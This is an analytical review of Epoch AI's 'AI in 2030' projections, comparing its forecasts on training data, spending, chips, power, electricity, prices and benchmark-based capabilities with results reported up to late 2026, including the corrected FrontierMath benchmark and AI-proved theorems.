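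Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold, but that would extend the supply by only another 2.3 years. The case for continued scaling therefore rests mostly on synthetic data, which models generate. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 37 trillion a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on trillions of generated tokens, which were derived from only tens of millions of tokens provided by humans.

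This works best where a computer can check the answer, as with software that has tests. Epoch AI concedes that models may be unable to generate examples of abilities far from what they have learned. Leading developers don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether the public text has run out.

### Money

The clusters that train the largest models of 2030 would cost over $100 billion according to Epoch's summary and about $200 billion according to the full report. The hardware cost of the largest clusters had grown 1.9x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. If costs grew at the same rate from there, they would pass $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2029.

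Investors might lose patience first. Epoch answered that AI companies' revenue would justify the spending at each stage if it kept tripling each year. It also estimated that doubling output in a tenth of the tasks people can do remotely would raise GDP by 1–2%. Investors may pay long before such gains arrive. Epoch's precedent is the web, where online sales took until about 2010 to match the technology investment of 1999. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the dotcom bubble burst in between.

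So far revenue has grown much faster than projected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Tripling each year from the start of 2025 would have given just under $40 billion by then. The total mixes two kinds of accounting, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

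OpenAI's revenue has since stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. But the two companies are so far ahead of the projection that it would not catch up until mid-2027 even if their combined revenue stayed at August's level.

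*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that four companies that build data centres, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. That total would pay for more than three of the clusters projected for 2030, though not all of it goes to AI. The strain is more likely to show in how the companies finance the spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need to draw on reserves or raise outside money.

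### Chips

Epoch expected installed AI chip capacity to grow 2.3x a year and reach the equivalent of 600 million Nvidia H100s by 2030. Capacity has grown faster, at 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. But the pace has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. If that total then grew 2.5x a year, it would reach 590 million in late 2029.

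Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Chip supply also limits the training projection, and the 2030 report understates how much. A frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of all installed chip capacity. If training compute grew 4x a year and chip capacity 2.3x, that share would reach 40% after five years. If training compute grew 5x a year, the share would reach 121%, which is impossible. If chip capacity instead grew 2.5x a year, the shares would be 26% and 80%. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025.

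Longer training runs would ease the problem, but Epoch AI expects their length to level off, because a model that trains for too long may be outperformed by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 without them. Growth of 5x a year until 2030 therefore looks very unlikely. The 3.8x a year needed to get from Grok 4 to 10²⁹ FLOP is more plausible, but it would still require one training run to use a far larger share of the world's chips than any run has so far.

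### Power

Power for frontier training had grown 2.1x a year. At that rate, it would grow about 41-fold in five years, so the largest runs would have to use about 245 MW in 2025 to reach 10 GW in 2030. Epoch says only that the largest runs of 2025 used more than 100 MW. Starting from 100 MW, they would reach about 4 GW.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946 MW. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Growth of 2.1x a year from 1,037 MW would reach 10 GW around the end of 2029. These capacities are for whole sites, though, and a site may run many jobs at once.

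The largest planned site would have 2,263 MW in 2028, far short of 10 GW. The five largest planned sites, which belong to different companies, would have about 9.1 GW in total. A 10 GW training run would have to span several sites, as Epoch expected; Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies could still start new ones in time for 2030.

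The money and power projections do not match well. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, 10 GW would cost $380 billion, nearly twice the full report's figure for a cluster.

### Electricity and emissions

Epoch AI gives two figures for AI's share of world electricity in 2030 because it used two growth rates. The 1.2% figure assumes that power for all AI, small models included, grows 1.6x a year. The 2.4% figure comes from a worked example in which AI's consumption doubles every year, in line with frontier training. Consumption starts at 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 and ends at 640 TWh, out of a world total of about 26,300 TWh.

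The worked example contains two errors. It reaches 640 TWh by doubling 10 TWh six times, but 2030 is seven years after 2023. A seventh annual doubling gives 1,280 TWh, nearly 5% of world electricity. The example also calculates that generating 640 TWh at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would emit 124 million tonnes, but the correct figure is 256 million. The published range of 0.03% (all solar power) to 0.3% (average grid) of world emissions therefore fits the case of 1.2% of world electricity. For 2.4%, the range should be about 0.07% to 0.7%, still well below the 2.5% that Epoch cites for commercial flights.

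Consumption already seems to be above both paths. A July 2026 overview in Epoch AI's data-centre series puts AI's power draw at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to that of New York state. Even 20 GW, running all year, comes to 175 TWh, while the doubling path implies 80 TWh for 2026 and the slower one about 40. A count of chips sold gives a lower figure of over 10 GW before overheads, or about 88 TWh a year if all the chips ran constantly. Part of the gap may exist because the paths started from too low an estimate, since Epoch's cross-check gave 23 TWh for the chips available in mid-2024.

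### The price of a given capability

Cheaper inference matters to the projections because businesses will only automate work at scale if running the models costs less than paying people. The 2030 report projected that the price of a given level of capability would keep falling at least tenfold a year. In September 2026 Epoch estimated the fall at about 13-fold a year. Over four years, a tenfold annual fall cuts the price by a factor of 10,000, and a 13-fold annual fall cuts it by a factor of about 28,600.

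How fast prices fall depends heavily on what one measures. Epoch AI reports falls of between 9x and 900x a year for different performance levels. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work showing that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2x on a harder one. Falling prices haven't reduced electricity use, because developers have used the savings to run more and larger models.

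### Automated research as a break in the trend

Most of the objections above concern a slowdown, but Epoch says progress could also beat its projections if AI takes over AI research. In its main scenario, it assumes that new algorithms need more compute to be useful and that AI research is automated alongside other work. But Epoch says it is "difficult to rule out rapid automation of AI R&D", which could reinforce itself as better models find better algorithms.

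METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace suggests that this break may have begun. It would show up in capabilities before chips or power, because software can improve within weeks while data centres take years to build. Full automation might not remove every limit. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

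## The 2030 projections for AI capabilities

The first half of *AI in 2030* covers the resources that go into AI, and the second half covers what the resulting models could do in software engineering, mathematics, biology and weather prediction. Epoch AI extrapolated trends in benchmarks that resemble work in these fields. It presented the results as a minimum because the method covers only tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

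### From scores to dates

Epoch collected scores from leaderboards and model announcements and kept only those that were probably records at the time. It then rescaled each one so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four answer options, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. Finally, Epoch fitted a sigmoid to the rescaled records, with the date as the only input.

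Two FrontierMath scores are enough to show how such a curve produces a date. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. Guessing gets almost no answers right, so the scores need no rescaling. In October 2025 the best score on a single run of Tiers 1–3 was 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). About five months later OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

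Replacing each score p with its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns a sigmoid into a straight line. The logit rises from −0.90 at 29% to 0 at 50%, so the line climbs 0.18 a month. It reaches 2.20, the logit of 90%, a year after the second score, in about March 2027. Small choices can shift this date considerably. If the line starts in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it climbs more slowly and reaches 90% only in August 2027.

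Epoch never specified the score at which a benchmark counts as solved. The faster of these two lines reaches 80% around the end of October 2026 and 95% in July 2027, so the choice of threshold alone can move a forecast by almost nine months. A threshold of 90% is reasonable, since errors in a benchmark's answers often prevent a perfect score.

Epoch drew a 90% prediction interval around each curve. This band should contain nine in ten new records if the sigmoid is the right shape and the errors follow a normal distribution. It doesn't account for the chance that the trend breaks or that the benchmark is defective, and Epoch says its overall uncertainty is larger.

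Epoch cites Owen's earlier study to support the method. But that study predicted scores from training compute, so its average error of 6 percentage points doesn't show how well release dates predict scores. Pimpale and colleagues tested release dates, and their typical error was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from dates.

### The forecasts and their status

| Subject | Forecast of September 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
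|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Solved in 2026 | Falls due at the end of the month |
| RE-Bench (research engineering tasks of about eight hours) | Solved in 2027 | Falls due in a year |
| FrontierMath | Solved "as early as 2027" | About 94% by September 2026, on corrected problems |
| Open-ended questions about biology lab protocols | Solved by 2030, with large uncertainty | Not yet due |
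| PoseBusters (predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein) | Solved "in the next few years" | No fixed date |
| AI assistants for desk research | Productivity up by at least 10–20% | Not yet due |
| Proving a substantive new theorem autonomously | "Plausible" before 2030 | Happened in 2026 |
| Drugs approved by 2030 | Few if any helped by the AI tools of 2025 | Not yet due |

The leading score on SWE-bench Verified was about 70% when Epoch made its forecast. Rising from 70% to 90% covers as much of the sigmoid as rising from 38% to 70%, so each of those 20 points is harder to gain, on average, than the 32 before them.

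Solving the benchmark would also mean less than its name suggests. It includes only bugs that come with a unit test (a short program that checks whether the fix works), and almost all involve one or two files. Epoch found no benchmark that thoroughly covers larger, open-ended jobs, such as building a new database from a list of requirements.

RE-Bench has no known maximum score, so Epoch set 100% at 1.5 on the benchmark's own scale, the low end of the estimated maximum. A 90% threshold is therefore 1.35. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less compute than the best human experts on TasteVal, which suggests that the 2027 date is not too ambitious, although a separate agent does the coding in TasteVal.

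A curve through record scores can also combine results from models with different strengths. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index by 164 to 167. If different models hold the records in two fields, a user can't get the best performance in both from one system.

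The productivity forecast is based on trials of coding assistants, which gave conflicting results. The full report gives 10–20% as the minimum productivity gain researchers should see on non-experimental work. Epoch AI's summary describes the same figure as what AI would "eventually" deliver, which makes it sound more like a central estimate. Mathematicians use AI tools much more than they did. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, and the figures don't measure time saved.

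### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

Epoch runs FrontierMath itself, so its mathematics forecast is the easiest to track closely. The published curve reached 70% in the first half of 2026.

In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for the limits of existing models by running them repeatedly. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 points, and the last added only 1.5. Across all runs of all models, AI had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%). Epoch estimated that with further runs of the same models, this share would level off below 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that seemed too hard for these models.

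The true error rate was about four times as high. In January 2026 Epoch had found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading program and one in the wording, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, also by Epoch AI. After human reviewers checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on June 12 and put the share of faulty problems at 42%, compared with its estimate of 7% at launch.

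The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. So 57% of the original Tiers 1–3 problems were sound, and models had solved the same share at least once by October 2025. The sound problems and the solved ones may not be exactly the same, since a model can sometimes find the expected answer to a flawed question. But many of the problems that had seemed too hard for AI were probably impossible to answer correctly.

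On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A few months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the original problems.

How much of the jump came from the corrections? Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro earned nothing on the faulty problems, and that the corrected ones are as hard as the rest. Dividing its old score by the share of sound problems then gives the score it would have had on the new version:

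| | GPT-5.4 Pro, original problems | GPT-5.4 Pro, sound problems only | Claude Fable 5, corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 50% | up to 87% | 87% |
| Tier 4 | 38% | up to 60% | 88% |

On Tiers 1–3, the corrections could account for the whole increase. On Tier 4, they could account for about 22 of the 50 points, and the other 28 must have come from better models. If GPT-5.4 Pro earned some credit on faulty problems, better models account for more of the increase in both cases.

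The models also improved on an unchanged set of problems. In late 2025, the Tier 4 record was GPT-5 Pro's 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Anthropic's models improved even faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Even if that score was on the original version, the same adjustment would raise it to 16% at most, far below Fable 5's 88%.

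Two other explanations are weaker. Allowing GPT-5 ten times as many tokens raised its score from 25% to 29%, but the October figure of 29% already reflects that increase. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to most of the problems and solutions. If its models had learned the answers, they should do worse on the problems that Epoch withheld. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the withheld problems and 52% on the rest, but in Tier 4 it scored 55% on the withheld problems and 25% on the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. On one Tier 4 problem, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

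By September the best score on FrontierMath was about 94%. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4 (97.6%), four more than Fable 5. It also solved the only problem left in the tier that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

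If solving FrontierMath means scoring 90%, models solved it at least three months before the earliest date in the forecast, but on the corrected version of the benchmark. Epoch had extrapolated scores on the uncorrected version, where they might never have reached 90% because more than two-fifths of the problems were faulty. The prediction interval could not account for this because the sigmoid's ceiling was fixed at 100% in advance.

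### New theorems

The method can't give a date for a task at which models always fail, because a score of zero has no finite logit. Epoch gave the example of asking a model to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem", a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. Epoch thought a model might plausibly do this before 2030 but gave no probability. The mathematicians it quoted were also unsure. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years.

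In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in Epoch's collection of open research questions. Then, in October, OpenAI released hundreds of preprints on open problems in most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

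Most of the results were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much theory. At least three results were important enough to earn a Fields Medal, and 90 were on problems that AI systems had ranked among the 500 most important in mathematics. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

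The month before, OpenAI had spent far more on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.

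Epoch's forecast was correct but much too cautious, mainly because it underestimated what a model able to solve FrontierMath could do, rather than because it misjudged benchmark scores. Mathematicians had told Epoch that such a model might check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work while humans chose the direction and supplied the insight. By the time models had solved the benchmark, they could also prove results that human experts had failed to prove.

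It is hard to tell from published successes how often a model fails, so tests on a fixed list of problems are a useful check. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded their answers. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates many calls to the same model, answered nine for $1,888. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

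The models still fail at most harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It required a full proof or disproof in Lean and allowed $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. By Epoch AI's later count, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68. Astra also solved all but one of the Tier 4 problems, so a model can saturate one benchmark and still fail at most of the problems in a harder one.

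### Drugs and weather

Epoch expected slower change wherever research depends on laboratories, patients or regulators. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through clinical trials and approval, so most drugs approved in 2030 were already in trials in 2025. About half of the remaining candidates fail at each of the three trial phases, so about one in eight passes all three.

The first serious challenge to the forecast is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so it could come between late 2029 and late 2030. At the average failure rate Epoch gives, the drug has about an even chance of passing this phase.

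Epoch gives two versions of the forecast, and approval of rentosertib by 2030 could contradict only the broader one. In its summary, Epoch predicts that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from "today's AI tools", meaning those of 2025. Rentosertib would not count because its designers used earlier tools. In the full report, Epoch makes the broader claim that AI's contributions are unlikely to lead to approved products on the market by 2030. Even so, a single approval would fit Epoch's reasoning about long trials, since the drug was already well into development when Epoch wrote.

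Epoch gave no date for weather prediction. AI methods already outperformed the best traditional forecasts by 10–30% on variables such as temperature and wind. Epoch expected further gains in predicting rare events like hurricanes, and thought those gains would depend heavily on collecting more observations.

### Other forecasters

Owen was one of many forecasters who expected too little progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

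On mathematics, Epoch's curve did better than Todd, who was more bullish than most but had predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The curve had passed 70% by the middle of that year. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the forecasts Todd scored were made before September 2025, when fewer results were available.

Epoch's trend predicted revenue less accurately than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, while Epoch's trend of tripling each year implied only about $59 billion. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.
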